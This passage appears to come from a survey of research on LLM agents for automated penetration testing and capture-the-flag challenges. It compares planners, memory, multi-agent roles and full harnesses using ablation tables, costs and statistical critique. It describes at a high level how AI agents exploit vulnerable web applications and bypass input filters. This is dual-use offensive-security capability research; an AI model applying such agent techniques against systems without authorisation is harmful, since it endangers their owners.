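| CMM | 5 | 17% |
| Full conversation | 2 | 40% |
| Processed results only | 2 | 49% |
| Running summary | 1 | 69% |

Summaries may have done worst because they left out the exact commands the agent needed to avoid. With five runs each, only the difference between the CMM and the running summary is statistically significant, and barely so (p = 0.048). Still, a short list of attempts did better here than the complete history, which is a reason not to treat "memory" as one component.

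### CHECKMATE: a conventional planner against simpler additions

PentestGPT v2 still relies on the language model to estimate how promising and how long each branch is. CHECKMATE, the system presented in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), gives more of the planning to an ordinary program. It uses *classical planning*, an older method in which every action has preconditions (facts that must be true before it can start) and effects (facts that become true afterwards).

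For example, an action that looks for flaws in a web application has the precondition that the agent has found one. In each round, the program works out which actions are possible, and a language model picks one. An LLM agent then carries it out, usually with a prepared command that needs only details such as the target's address. A parser or a language model turns the output into facts for the program. A conventional planner needs to know every effect of an action in advance, but the results of scanning an unknown machine can't be known beforehand, so CHECKMATE adds such effects after the action has run.

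Wang and colleagues compared CHECKMATE with Claude Code and two simpler extensions of Claude Code. One extension retrieved information from descriptions of more than 14,000 specialised tools and attack modules. The other kept a structured plan in a JSON file and updated it after every command. Each method attempted 20 tasks three times.

All four methods obtained a remote shell at least once, so that measure of success doesn't distinguish them. CHECKMATE was the most efficient, with the lowest median cost and time. Retrieval and the plan file also made Claude Code more efficient, but by a smaller amount.

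Wang and colleagues give more detail for CHECKMATE and ordinary Claude Code:

| | CHECKMATE | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per task | $0.68 | about $1.45 |
| Average time per task | 7.75 minutes | about 17 minutes |
| Tasks solved in all three runs | 100% | 75% |
| Variation in cost | 0.129 | 0.451 |
| Variation in time | 0.093 | 0.325 |

The last two rows give the standard deviation divided by the mean, so CHECKMATE's costs varied by about 13% and Claude Code's by about 45%. The cost and time figures come from 20 tasks that both systems could solve, so they leave out the money either system would waste on tasks it couldn't solve.

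The gap in consistency looks large partly because the standard is strict. An agent that succeeds in 91% of attempts on every task will solve a given task three times in a row only 75% of the time. If this comparison also used 20 tasks, Claude Code failed to solve five of them consistently, and the difference narrowly misses significance on the exact test (p = 0.0625). On a larger set of 120 vulnerable applications, CHECKMATE obtained a user-level shell in 88% of attempts, outperforming Claude Code at this stage.

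The comparison doesn't isolate the planner's effect, because CHECKMATE also has a library of prepared commands. On one task, CHECKMATE needed 3 steps and Claude Code needed 26. Claude Code's first scans failed because they lacked administrator rights. Instead of rerunning them with those rights, it wrote its own scanner and searched the ports in several incomplete passes. A prepared scan command could have prevented much of this without a planner. Claude Code with the prepared commands but no planner would have been a useful fifth version. The retrieval version comes close, but it found only tool descriptions and still had to write the commands itself.

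### Guidance that saves steps

A component can make an agent much faster without letting it solve anything new. *Staying on the Attack Path* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Intentest, an agent for web challenges that runs on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Intentest keeps a graph of confirmed facts and the lines of investigation that follow from them. A retrieval module compares the graph with earlier attacks and suggests the next step.

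Intentest solved 88.2% of the challenges, which is consistent with 30 of 34. It solved the same ones when the researchers switched off the suggestions, but successful runs took 11 rounds on average instead of 7. The suggestions made no difference on easy challenges but reduced the average on hard ones from 18.3 rounds to 9.4. Failed runs were slightly longer with suggestions, at 34 rounds instead of 31. If the set had 34 challenges, the suggestions saved about 23% of all rounds.

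Each challenge had a limit of 40 rounds, which gave the slower version enough time to finish. With a limit of 15, the suggestions would probably have raised the success rate as well. A removal test can therefore show that a component has no effect on success only because the limit is high.

The researchers conclude that the fact graph determines which challenges the agent can solve, but they never tested the agent without it. Their only evidence comes from replacing the whole harness with VulnBot, an agent that shares its notes as plain text and solved 44.1% of the challenges with the same model.

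### Learning from failed attempts

*MazeRunner* describes an agent with a persistent store of tasks and clues, and a reviewer. When a task fails, the reviewer classifies the cause as the wrong line of attack, a faulty command or a missing prerequisite, and the planner uses that diagnosis to revise its tasks. With GPT-5.2 on five machines, the full system completed 73.5% of subtasks, compared with 58.8% without the store and 51.5% without the reviewer. These percentages are consistent with 50, 40 and 35 of 68 subtasks. Removing the store increased token use by about 27%, and removing the reviewer increased it by more than 80%.

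These losses are probably overestimated. The researchers chose the five machines because the full system had already broken into them, so any luck in those earlier runs favours the full system. Subtasks on the same machine also depend on each other, since an agent that never gets in will miss every later subtask, so the evidence is closer to five independent results than to 68.

Reviewing a failure also takes time and money that the agent could have spent on trying again. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares reviewing with retrying on AutoPenBench, a set of 33 penetration-testing tasks, starting from a deliberately minimal agent. One alternative, ACE, writes lessons from earlier attempts into a playbook. The paper's own system, also called CyberEvolver, diagnoses each failed run and then rewrites parts of its harness, including the instructions, shell rules, output processing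 and stored skills. It keeps several versions so that one bad change doesn't affect all later attempts.

The table gives the number of tasks solved at least once:

| Model | Plain retries, 4 attempts | ACE, 4 attempts | Plain retries, 16 attempts | CyberEvolver, up to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.6 | 12 | 17 | 20 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.9 | 15 | 20 | 24 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.6 | 12 | 14 | 22 |
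| Qwen3-235B | 7.6 | 12 | 8 | 21 |

The fractions in the first column are averages that Fan and colleagues estimated from 16 runs. They compare ACE with 16 plain retries, but also say that ACE's scores come from four attempts, so four plain retries are the fairer comparison. Compared with four retries, ACE did better with one model and worse with the other three. None of these differences exceeds five tasks, so they may all be due to chance.

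CyberEvolver solved more tasks than 16 plain retries with every model. The gains of three and four tasks are too small to pass the exact test, but the gains of 8 with MiniMax-M2.5 and 13 with Qwen3-235B are probably real. Plain retries helped little after four attempts, which suggests that the starting agent kept failing for the same reasons. Both methods had the same maximum number of attempts, but CyberEvolver makes extra model calls to summarise each run, diagnose the failure and rewrite the harness, so its gains would be smaller at equal cost.

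## Removing roles from multi-agent teams

Researchers can remove a role from a team of agents, as they can a tool. Udeshi and colleagues did this with D-CIPHER, which they modelled on human competition teams.

### How D-CIPHER divides the work

D-CIPHER has three kinds of agent. They share one container, so a file that one agent creates is available to the others, but each has a different view of the run:

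| Role | What it sees | What it can do | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-prompter | The challenge description, files and server | Explore for up to 5 rounds | A starting prompt for the planner |
| Planner | The starting prompt, its own full history and the executors' summaries | Run commands, delegate tasks, submit the flag or give up, for up to 30 rounds | Instructions for one task at a time |
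| Executor | The challenge details, its task and its own recent work | Run commands, write scripts and decompile programs, for up to 100 rounds | A summary of the result |

The planner has no dedicated tool for creating files and can't decompile programs, which discourages it from solving the challenge alone. It sees only an executor's summary, not the commands the executor ran. On the QR puzzle 1black0white, the planner first delegated two small tasks to examine the file. A short description of the contents was enough for it to delegate the conversion and decoding.

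Each delegated task goes to a new executor with an empty history. Udeshi and colleagues chose this because a single agent accumulates irrelevant output and failed attempts, then loses track of the overall problem or invents details. The harness shows an executor only its last five commands and their outputs, but keeps all the executor's written reasoning.

The planner therefore has to repeat anything a new executor needs from earlier tasks. On one cryptography challenge, every new GPT-4o executor had to re-examine files left by the previous one, which eventually led to errors. On a reverse-engineering challenge, a Claude planner passed the findings along properly, and the team succeeded.

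### Removing the planner and the auto-prompter

Udeshi and colleagues ran the reduced versions on the 200 challenges of NYU CTF Bench, with a combined limit of $3 per challenge for all agents. Without the auto-prompter, the planner started from a fixed template. Without the planner, a single executor received the auto-prompter's text and worked on the whole challenge.

| Version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
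|---|---|---|
| Full system | 19.0% (38) | 10.5% (21) |
| Without the planner | 14.0% (28) | 9.0% (18) |
| Without the auto-prompter | 22.0% (44) | 9.5% (19) |

With Claude, the system solved ten fewer challenges without the planner. That difference is statistically significant on the exact McNemar test if the reduced version solved at most five challenges that the full system missed. With GPT-4o, the system solved only three fewer without the planner. Lowering GPT-4o's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words, from 1.0 to 0.95 also lost three challenges, so a drop of that size is weak evidence that the planner helps.

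Besides ending the planning, removing the planner left the executor to solve a whole challenge in one history, apparently still with only its last five outputs in view. That limit suits short tasks better than long ones, and a plain agent with a full transcript might have done better. The scoring rule may also have helped the full team, because a challenge counted as solved if the flag appeared anywhere in the agents' conversations, even if an executor never reported it to the planner.

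Without the auto-prompter, GPT-4o solved two fewer challenges and Claude solved six more. Claude solved 11 binary exploitation challenges instead of 5, one more web challenge and one fewer reverse engineering challenge. Because of that one loss, Claude's net gain of six can't be statistically significant in the exact test (p is at least 0.07), and GPT-4o's loss of two is even weaker evidence. Removing the auto-prompter didn't help Claude on Cybench, where it solved eight tasks instead of nine, or on the HackTheBox set, where it solved 22 either way.

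The logs contain some evidence that the auto-prompter can do harm. Udeshi and colleagues examined five binary-exploitation challenges that Claude solved only without it. In one, misleading encoded text led the auto-prompter to direct the team towards the wrong variables. In two others, it learned almost nothing useful from its exploration. In the fourth, it described the flaw and the attack correctly, but the planner still failed. In the fifth, its plan covered the right steps in too little detail. Some of these failures may be due to chance.

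Changing the model changed both the agent that wrote the starting prompt and the agents that used it. Claude may write worse prompts than GPT-4o for these challenges, or it may need a generated prompt less. Giving GPT-4o's prompts to Claude's planner, and Claude's prompts to GPT-4o's planner, would help distinguish these explanations.

The roles also affected cost. With Claude, a solved challenge cost $0.52 on average in the full system, $0.36 without the planner and $0.74 without the auto-prompter. These averages leave out failed runs, where most of the money went. Over all 200 challenges, the full system averaged $2.06 per challenge with Claude and $0.96 with GPT-4o. Claude failed most often by exhausting the budget (105 challenges), and GPT-4o by giving up (145).

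### Strong planners with weaker executors

If planning is the hard part, a strong planner should be able to direct cheaper executors. Udeshi and colleagues tested this with five pairs of models, using the stronger one for both the planner and the auto-prompter:

| Planner | Weaker executor | Solved with weaker executor | Solved with the planner's model in every role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.0% | 19.0% |
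| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | 6.5% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 3.0% |

Four of the five pairs did worse with the weaker executor, and the fifth differed by one challenge. A strong executor without a planner did slightly better than a strong planner with a weak executor (14.0% against 13.0% for Claude, and 9.0% against 6.5% for GPT-4o). Good instructions apparently don't make up for weak execution. The mixed teams were much cheaper, though. GPT-4o's cost per solved challenge fell from $0.22 to $0.03. Udeshi and colleagues didn't test a weak planner with strong executors or a team of only weak models, so the results don't show how much the strong planners helped.

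### Adding an evaluator and a planner to GPT-5

Bouchari and colleagues added roles instead of removing them. They started with only an executor running on GPT-5, added an evaluator that can block its actions, and then added a planner. The planner names a likely vulnerability, and both the executor and the evaluator receive its plan.

Each version attempted 30 web challenges three times:

| | Executor | + evaluator | + planner |
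|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once (of 30) | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Solved in all three runs | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Successful runs (of 90) | 45 | 50 | 53 |
| Average executor steps | 31.6 | 28.8 | 24.1 |
| Average cost | $0.90 | $0.64 | $0.59 |
| Average time in seconds | 337 | 799 | 926 |

The extra roles made success more reliable but did not increase the number of challenges solved at least once in three attempts (pass@3), so reporting only pass@3 would have hidden their effect.

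The disagreements between repeated runs suggest a standard error of roughly 3 for the total gain of 8 successful runs, so the gain is probably real for these 30 challenges. The separate gains of 5 and 3 runs could each be due to chance. The evaluator accounts for more of the extra successes and most of the saving in cost, so Bouchari and colleagues' claim that the planner brought the largest improvement is true only of the number of steps. They never tested the planner without the evaluator, so the planner's effect in a simpler team is unknown.

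Most of the saved steps came from failed runs. Successful runs took about 11 steps in every version, but when the lone executor was failing, it often continued to the 50-step limit. In one such run, it found a way past a website's input filter by step 31, then abandoned it and searched image files for the flag until it ran out of steps. The version with a planner tended to quit after about 40 steps. Late steps usually have the longest prompts, which may be why adding the evaluator reduced cost by 29% but steps by only 9%.

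Whether the team is worth using depends on whether money or time is more limited. Three lone-executor runs in a row take about 1,010 seconds, cost $2.70 and solve 19 challenges. One run of the full team takes almost as long but costs $0.59 and solves 17.7 challenges on average. Running the three executors in parallel would take about a third of the time, provided that a checker can recognise the correct flag.

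### How a plan changes the evaluator

The evaluator can't see the full history of a run, but a plan gives it something to compare each action with. Bouchari and colleagues measured its rejections as a share of the executor's steps:

| | Easy challenges | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a plan | 5% | 15% | 18% |
| With a plan | 11% | 15% | 13% |

Without a plan, rejections became more frequent as the challenges got harder. The rate varied less when there was a plan, so the researchers conclude that the planner handles some of the difficulty that would otherwise lead to rejected actions.

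They also argue that a plan makes rejections more constructive, because the difference in rejection rates between solved and unsolved challenges narrows. The evidence is mixed. On medium challenges, the evaluator with a plan rejected slightly more often in solved cases (18%) than in unsolved ones (16%). On the hard challenges, of which there were only four, the difference was larger with a plan (9% against 14%) than without one (16% against 19%).

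The planner identified the right vulnerability in 23 of the 30 challenges, and the team solved 19 of those. Three of the other four seem to have been cross-site scripting challenges, which require a browser that the agents didn't have. Adding a browser would probably help more with these than adding another role.

### Sampling settings

In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) used 50 challenges from NYU CTF Bench to test three settings of D-CIPHER's underlying model: temperature, *top-p* (which restricts the model to the most likely next words) and the maximum number of tokens (short pieces of text). They say that they identified the best coordination settings for a multi-agent system, but they kept D-CIPHER's roles the same.

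Claude 4 Sonnet solved 38 challenges at a temperature of 1.0, more than at any lower temperature. It also solved 38 at a top-p of 1.0, compared with about 32 to 34 at values up to 0.85. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it solved 38 as well, more than with 2,048 or 8,192. But these three values are D-CIPHER's defaults, so the three scores of 38 are probably from the same run. If that run scored high by chance, it would make all three defaults look good.

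GPT-4.1 solved 20 challenges with the defaults and 21 at its best temperature, 0.6. Raising the token limit to 8,192 cut its score to 10. Shao, Rani and colleagues suggest that longer outputs distract the model. They don't report repeated runs, and a higher limit alone doesn't force a model to write more, so the result needs a second test. A study that removes a role should hold temperature and the token limit fixed, because changing them can affect the score as much as removing the role does.

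The researchers also had a language model classify the reasons for D-CIPHER's failures. Gaps in security knowledge were the most common reason, and incorrect delegation was among the rarer ones. This suggests that passing work between agents was not D-CIPHER's main weakness, although a model reading a log may miss cases where the planner failed to pass on a necessary fact.

The extended version (2025) lists the result for each challenge, including the five on which the auto-prompter had apparently hurt Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had solved all five without it. Claude 4 Sonnet failed three of them in the default system, which normally includes the auto-prompter. These are single runs, but the new failures make bad luck a less convincing explanation for the earlier ones.

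### Reviewers in vulnerability-discovery teams

CTF challenges give little credit for catching a false claim, so a reviewer may be more useful to a team that searches code for unknown flaws. *Co-RedTeam* (He, Fox and colleagues, 2026) tested two reviewing roles. In the first stage of the system, an analysis agent proposes vulnerabilities and a critique agent approves them, rejects them or asks for better evidence. In the second, a planner tries to exploit the flaw, and a validation agent checks each action before it runs.

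The table gives success rates with one component removed at a time. The full system's scores match its results with Gemini 2.5 Pro. BountyBench is a set of real-world security tasks, and CyberGym asks agents to reproduce known vulnerabilities.

| Version | Cybench | BountyBench, exploiting | BountyBench, detecting | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 59.1% | 60.0% | 12.5% | 31.5% |
| Without critique | not applicable | not applicable | 10.0% | not applicable |
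| Without validation | 52.3% | 42.5% | 7.5% | 28.3% |
| Without long-term memory | 50.0% | 40.0% | 7.5% | 22.6% |
| Without execution | 17.5% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 14.3% |

The BountyBench figures are all multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 tasks of each kind. If so, the system made one fewer detection without the critique agent, too small a difference to show that the agent helps. Without the validation agent, it completed seven fewer exploits. That difference would be statistically significant only if the reduced version solved at most one task that the full system missed.

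Removing the execution role hurt performance far more than removing either reviewer. Execution is formally a role in this team, but removing it takes away all feedback from running code, which a single agent also needs. The results support checking actions before they run. They don't show that several agents are better than one, because He, Fox and colleagues did not remove the planner or merge the roles into one agent with the same tools and memory.

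*MAVUL* (2025) reports a larger effect from a second opinion. In this system, an analyst agent looks for vulnerabilities in code and discusses its conclusions with a security architect agent. Removing the architect raised the rate of missed vulnerabilities from 43.5% to 81.0%. More rounds of discussion raised a measure of correct answers from 3.5% to 17.5%, though the team was still wrong most of the time. This increase suggests that the analyst did not miss fewer flaws simply by raising more alarms.

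Removing the planner can also cause large losses. In *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026), success fell from 82.9% to 53.7% without it. But this planner also collects evidence from the code and works out how the vulnerability behaves. The version without it had to write an attack directly from a public description of the flaw, so the 29-point loss reflects the combined value of planning and reading the code first.

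### Teams and single strong agents

*EviRepair* (2026) isolates the division of labour better than any of these studies. Its system repairs vulnerabilities in two stages, diagnosis and patching, with several agents in each. The researchers replaced the team in one stage, the other stage or both with a single agent:

| | Single agent for patching | Team for patching |
|---|---|---|
| **Single agent for diagnosis** | 60.87% | 69.13% |
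| **Team for diagnosis** | 67.83% | 73.04% |

Using a team helped in either stage, but using teams in both gained 3.05 points less than the sum of the separate gains (73.04 − 69.13 − 67.83 + 60.87 = −3.05), so the two benefits overlap. The researchers say that the stages reinforce each other, but their explanation describes each stage as a backup for the other, because each team includes an independent check that can catch an error the other stage missed. The checks may therefore matter more than the number of agents, and a single agent that had to pass the same checks might gain much of the benefit.

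A team can also lose information or give conflicting advice. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, read the logs of several penetration-testing systems and found examples of both. In one system, an executor reported so little after a failure that the planner assigned nearly the same task again. In another, three supervising agents gave the executor competing suggestions. The best-scoring system avoided much of this by running several identical agents in parallel. Each had a different lead and little need to communicate, so the setup was closer to several independent attempts than to dividing up a job.

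Better models may reduce the need for imposed roles, since they can keep track of more information and decide for themselves when to plan. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) cites earlier work in which the benefits of teams shrank as models improved, and the strongest models working alone often outperformed teams. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) examined problems that each model could solve alone and found that models did worse when they had to coordinate, by an amount that depended on the task and the model's capability. Simple prompt changes reduced some of the communication failures, so the loss also depends partly on the prompts.

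In the security results, the benefit of roles doesn't decline steadily as models improve. D-CIPHER's planner increased the number of challenges solved more with Claude than with the weaker GPT-4o. With the much newer GPT-5, Bouchari and colleagues' planner and evaluator didn't increase the number of challenges solved at least once, but they made success more consistent. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.5, solved 19 of the same 30 challenges with one attempt at each, slightly more than the GPT-5 team's average of 17.7. It was also faster, at 285 seconds, but cost more than twice as much. Because both the model and the harness differed, this shows that a strong agent can do well without imposed roles, but not that GPT-5 would do as well without them.

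For a strong model on web challenges, the best-supported reason to impose roles is therefore to make success cheaper and more consistent, if the extra time is acceptable. Parallel work may be another reason. One of the 30 challenges required actions to overlap in time. Bouchari and colleagues' multi-agent team couldn't do this because its agents worked strictly in sequence. Claude Code could have started sub-agents in parallel, but it never identified that the challenge required them.

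## The same model in different complete harnesses

A harness can rank quite differently when it is compared only with systems that run the same model. *AWE* (2026) describes a web-testing agent that solved 54 of the 104 XBOW challenges (51.9%) with Claude Sonnet 4, and compares it with MAPTA, which had solved 80 (76.9%) with GPT-5. But AWE scored higher than all five of the older penetration-testing systems that Deng and colleagues ran with Claude Sonnet 4. The best of those reached only 46%, even though Deng and colleagues kept the best of three trials.

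### Three plain agents with GPT-5

In July 2026, Dhakal and colleagues compared three plain agents, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, each running the same GPT-5 model with a limit of $0.75 per challenge. Each agent attempted all 104 XBOW challenges twice. The researchers also ran Codex with two security-specific prompts, one that added detailed instructions to the task and one placed in the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions).

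| Agent | First pass | Second pass | Solved at least once | Solved twice | Changed outcome | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | 22 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | 23 | $11.93 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | 26 | $12.00 |
| Codex, detailed task prompt | 64 | 58 | 68 | 54 | 14 | $32.81 |
| Codex, system prompt | 60 | 68 | 75 | 53 | 22 | $32.28 |

Codex's first-pass lead is statistically significant over both OpenCode (p = 0.015) and Pi (p = 0.023), and its lead was larger on the second pass. None of the three agents has a security component, so ordinary features of a coding agent can change the score by more than ten challenges. Dhakal and colleagues observe that OpenCode and Pi gave up earlier on many challenges they were failing. This saved money but left fewer chances to recover from a dead end. Codex may also have had an advantage because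 OpenAI designed it around its own models.

Much of Codex's lead over OpenCode disappears at similar cost. Two passes of OpenCode cost $23.86 and solve 67 challenges at least once, while one pass of Codex costs $27.71 and solves 70.

Pi's results show how misleading a single pass can be. It solved 19 challenges only on the first pass and 7 only on the second, a significant difference by the usual standard (exact McNemar test, p = 0.029) even though the harness was the same. One such result among the five rows of the table could easily be chance, but the gap of 12 between Pi's two passes is as large as Codex's first-pass lead over it.

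Both security prompts lowered the average score and raised the cost by about 17%. Codex solved an average of 61 challenges per pass with the detailed prompt and 64 with the system prompt, compared with 70 with the default. The standard error of these differences is about three challenges, judging by how often outcomes changed between identical passes. The detailed prompt's loss of nine is therefore probably real, but the system prompt's loss of six could be chance. Neither result suggests that Codex needed more security instructions.

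### MAPTA and PentestGPT v2 against Codex

Dhakal and colleagues then compared Codex with the published scores of two specialised systems, matching the model as closely as they could:

| Model | Specialised system | Codex, average of two passes | Gap in points | Codex, solved at least once in two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | MAPTA, 76.9% | 67.3% | 9.6 | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | PentestGPT v2, 85.0% | 79.8% | 5.2 | 88.5% |

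Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun either specialised system, so the budgets and reasoning settings differed. The targets may have differed too, because Dhakal's team had to repair about 40 of the applications and MAPTA's designers had made their own repairs to 43.

MAPTA's lead of ten challenges is probably too large to be chance if its results vary about as much as Codex's. It also cost less, at $21.38 for all 104 challenges, so a larger budget doesn't explain the lead. According to David and Gervais (2025) in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, MAPTA used only one agent on XBOW, so the several agent roles that Dhakal and colleagues list among its components don't explain the lead either. In the full design, a coordinator delegates work to sandbox agents and a validation agent tests each proposed attack. On XBOW, the coordinator ran shell commands and Python scripts itself,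 and the flag replaced the validation agent. David and Gervais considered one agent sufficient because the applications were fairly simple.

The 9.6-point gap is therefore between two single agents with similar basic tools, and it doesn't measure the effect of dividing work among roles. The difference might come from the prompt, the stopping rules or the information each agent received at the start. MAPTA received a description of each challenge as well as its address, while Dhakal and colleagues mention only the address in their procedure.

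The overall lead also doesn't hold in every category. MAPTA solved 85% of the challenges on server-side template injection, in which an attacker's input runs as part of the code that builds a web page, while Codex averaged 50%. On cross-site scripting, in which the attacker's code runs in another user's browser, Codex averaged 72% and MAPTA solved 57%. If both papers labelled the challenges the same way, MAPTA solved about 4.5 more challenges than Codex in the first category and about 3.5 fewer in the second. A designer would learn more from the reasons for these differences than from the overall gap.

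The gap between PentestGPT v2 and Codex is smaller than it looks because it compares PentestGPT v2's best of three trials with an average for Codex. Using PentestGPT v2's average of 83% reduces the gap to 3.2 points, or about three challenges, which is within the normal variation between runs. The two systems also meet Dhakal and colleagues' standard for being practically comparable, which is a gap of 5 points or less.

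It is unclear whether PentestGPT v2 is cheaper than Codex. Its published cost of $0.18 per challenge is a median, whereas the $0.49 for Codex is a mean. Codex's failed attempts averaged $1.43 and its successful ones $0.25, so a few expensive failures raise the mean well above the cost of a typical challenge. Codex was faster, with a median time of 106 seconds compared with 3.2 minutes for PentestGPT v2.

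### How a weak starting agent inflates the gains

The build-up test of PentestGPT v2 gave a very different impression of its components. There, typed tools, tree search and memory together raised the score by 31 points. Placing plain Codex among the versions from that test, all with GPT-5.2, shows why:

| Agent | XBOW score |
|---|---|
| PentestGPT v2's base agent | 54% |
| + typed tools and skills | 68% |
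| + tree search | 77% |
| Plain Codex, average of two passes | 79.8% |
| + memory (complete PentestGPT v2), best of three trials | 85% |

Codex has none of the three components, yet it scored slightly higher than the version with two of them. Codex solved about 83 challenges and the base agent about 56, though both are general agents with a shell. Most of the 31 points may therefore reflect the base agent's weakness rather than what the security components would add to a good agent.

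This can happen because a general coding agent can do some of what the components do without them, for example by reading an error and correcting a malformed command. If the starting agent does such things badly, the first component that fixes them appears responsible for the whole improvement. The measured gain is correct for that starting agent, but it overstates what a designer would gain by adding the component to Codex.

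Differences in setup limit this comparison. PentestGPT v2 ran GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, and the prompts, budgets and stopping rules differed. Codex also ran on Kali Linux, which includes many security programs. The repaired targets could account for only part of the gap. The complete PentestGPT v2 solved about 88 challenges, so no more than 16 can have been unsolvable in its version of the benchmark. Even if Codex solved all 16 after the repairs, subtracting them from its score would leave it 11 ahead of the base agent.

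Neither team added the three components to Codex itself, so these results don't show that the components would add only 3 to 5 points to it. The gain might be larger, because Codex still fails about 20 challenges and PentestGPT v2 might solve many of those.

The older specialised systems are also weak baselines. Deng and colleagues ran five of them with GPT-5, and each system's best score from three trials fell between 40% and 49%. Plain Codex averaged 67% with the same model. A new system can therefore beat all five by a wide margin and still do no better than a coding assistant.

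Extra instructions also had opposite effects in a weak and a strong harness. Deng and colleagues gave the original PentestGPT the tool documentation it lacked, and its XBOW score rose from 27% to 38%. The detailed security prompt lowered Codex's score by about 9 points. Part of this contrast may come from the model, since PentestGPT was running an older one. The documentation also fixed a problem that Codex may not have had.

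### Thirteen specialised harnesses and two plain agents

In a larger comparison under common conditions, Peng and colleagues tested 13 open-source penetration-testing systems and two plain coding agents, all using DeepSeek-Chat v3.2. They ran each twice on 22 XBOW challenges. A success earned 2 points on an easy challenge, 3 on a medium one and 5 on a hard one, for a maximum of 130 over both runs.

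The specialised systems scored from 18 to 88. The two plain agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code with short prompts, scored 72 and 69. With the same model, four of the 13 specialised systems scored higher than both plain agents, and the other nine scored lower than both.

Two of the specialised systems allow closer comparisons because they are built on coding agents that were also tested alone. XBow-Competition, which adds a skill library to Kimi CLI, scored 77, five points more than plain Kimi CLI. Without its knowledge base, it scored 71, about the same as the plain agent. Tinyctfer, which runs on Claude Code, scored 68, one point less than plain Claude Code. These differences are small, given that one success on a hard challenge is worth five points.

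Judging by the logs, added structure can cancel out its own benefits. Tinyctfer requires the model to test attacks through a Python tool instead of ordinary terminal commands. On a cross-site scripting challenge that Tinyctfer failed, its script recorded only that the website had blocked an attempt. Plain Claude Code sent the request directly, saw the full error message, which named the forbidden character, and solved the challenge.

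Peng and colleagues drew conclusions about roles, plans and memory by comparing complete systems and reading logs. They did not vary any of the three in a controlled experiment. The evidence on roles is mixed. Multi-agent systems took the top two places, but three of the best six specialised systems worked as single agents. Two of those three had extra agents that the model never called.

The evidence on memory is more suggestive. H-Pentest, which summarises its history whenever it passes 6,400 tokens, scored 48. LuaN1aoAgent, which maintains a graph of confirmed findings and their causes, scored 83. That fits the researchers' view that memory management is a key factor. However, the top scorer, CTFSOLVER, has no memory compression. It divides each challenge into short tasks, so its history rarely fills the context. These systems also differ in prompts, tools and planning, so the scores again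 can't show how much of the difference is due to memory.

The controlled experiments concern knowledge bases and the number of tools (a third set compares models). Six systems ran with and without their knowledge bases:

| System | With knowledge base | Without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | 88 | 84 | −4 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | 83 | 90 | +7 |
| XBow-Competition | 77 | 71 | −6 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 55 | 61 | +6 |
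| H-Pentest | 48 | 49 | +1 |
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 | +15 |

Removing the knowledge base raised four scores and lowered two. Most of the changes are small enough that two or three runs ending differently could account for them. Cruiser's gain of 15 is the clearest, and the logs contain a possible explanation. Its knowledge base contained sample passwords, and the agent kept trying variations on them instead of working out the real login. Without them, it found the right username and password itself.

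LuaN1aoAgent and Cruiser let the model decide when to search their knowledge bases. LuaN1aoAgent completed a search in 22 of 44 runs, and Cruiser in only 9. CTFSOLVER instead runs stored test scripts on every page it finds, which reliably helped it on a challenge built around a publicly known vulnerability. Removing the scripts lowered its score by 4 points, which amounts to two fewer successes on that one easy challenge. CTFAgent's retrieval component, which searched automatically, had a much larger benefit on InterCode-CTF. Automatic search may help more than a search tool that the model has to choose to use, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

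In the other experiment, Peng and colleagues gave CyberStrikeAI either 30 or 115 tools. It scored 55 with 30 tools and 58 with 115, a difference equal to solving one medium challenge. With fewer tools, the agent wrote more of its own code, and Python's share of its tool calls rose from 11% on easy challenges to 29% on medium ones. With all 115 tools, it failed the cross-site scripting challenge mentioned above without calling the tool made for that kind of flaw.

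### Running several harnesses together

Even if no harness is clearly best, different harnesses might solve different tasks. Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) tested this on 33 Cybench tasks in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*. They ran the same model, alias2-mini, in five harnesses, with one run per task. They then ran four of the harnesses (all except Mistral Vibe) in parallel on each task, first separately and then with a shared file for notes. When one found the flag, the run ended for all four.

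| Setup | Tasks solved (of 33) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 |
| Codex | 15 | $1,713 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | $970 |
| GCAI | 10 | $1,279 |
| CAI | 7 | $727 |
| Four in parallel, without sharing | 17 | $7,322 |
| Four in parallel, with shared notes | 19 | $5,480 |

Most of the authors work at Alias Robotics, which makes the model, CAI and GCAI. The company's own harnesses did not outperform the others, but it has an interest in the conclusion that its system for combining harnesses is best.

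The harnesses mostly solved the same tasks. Claude Code and Codex shared 14 of their 15 successes. Codex solved every task that GCAI did and five more, a difference that just misses significance on the exact test (p = 0.0625). Codex also solved nine tasks that CAI missed, while CAI solved one that Codex missed (p = 0.02). But only CAI was limited to $10 and 100 turns per run, so it may have failed some tasks because it reached those limits.

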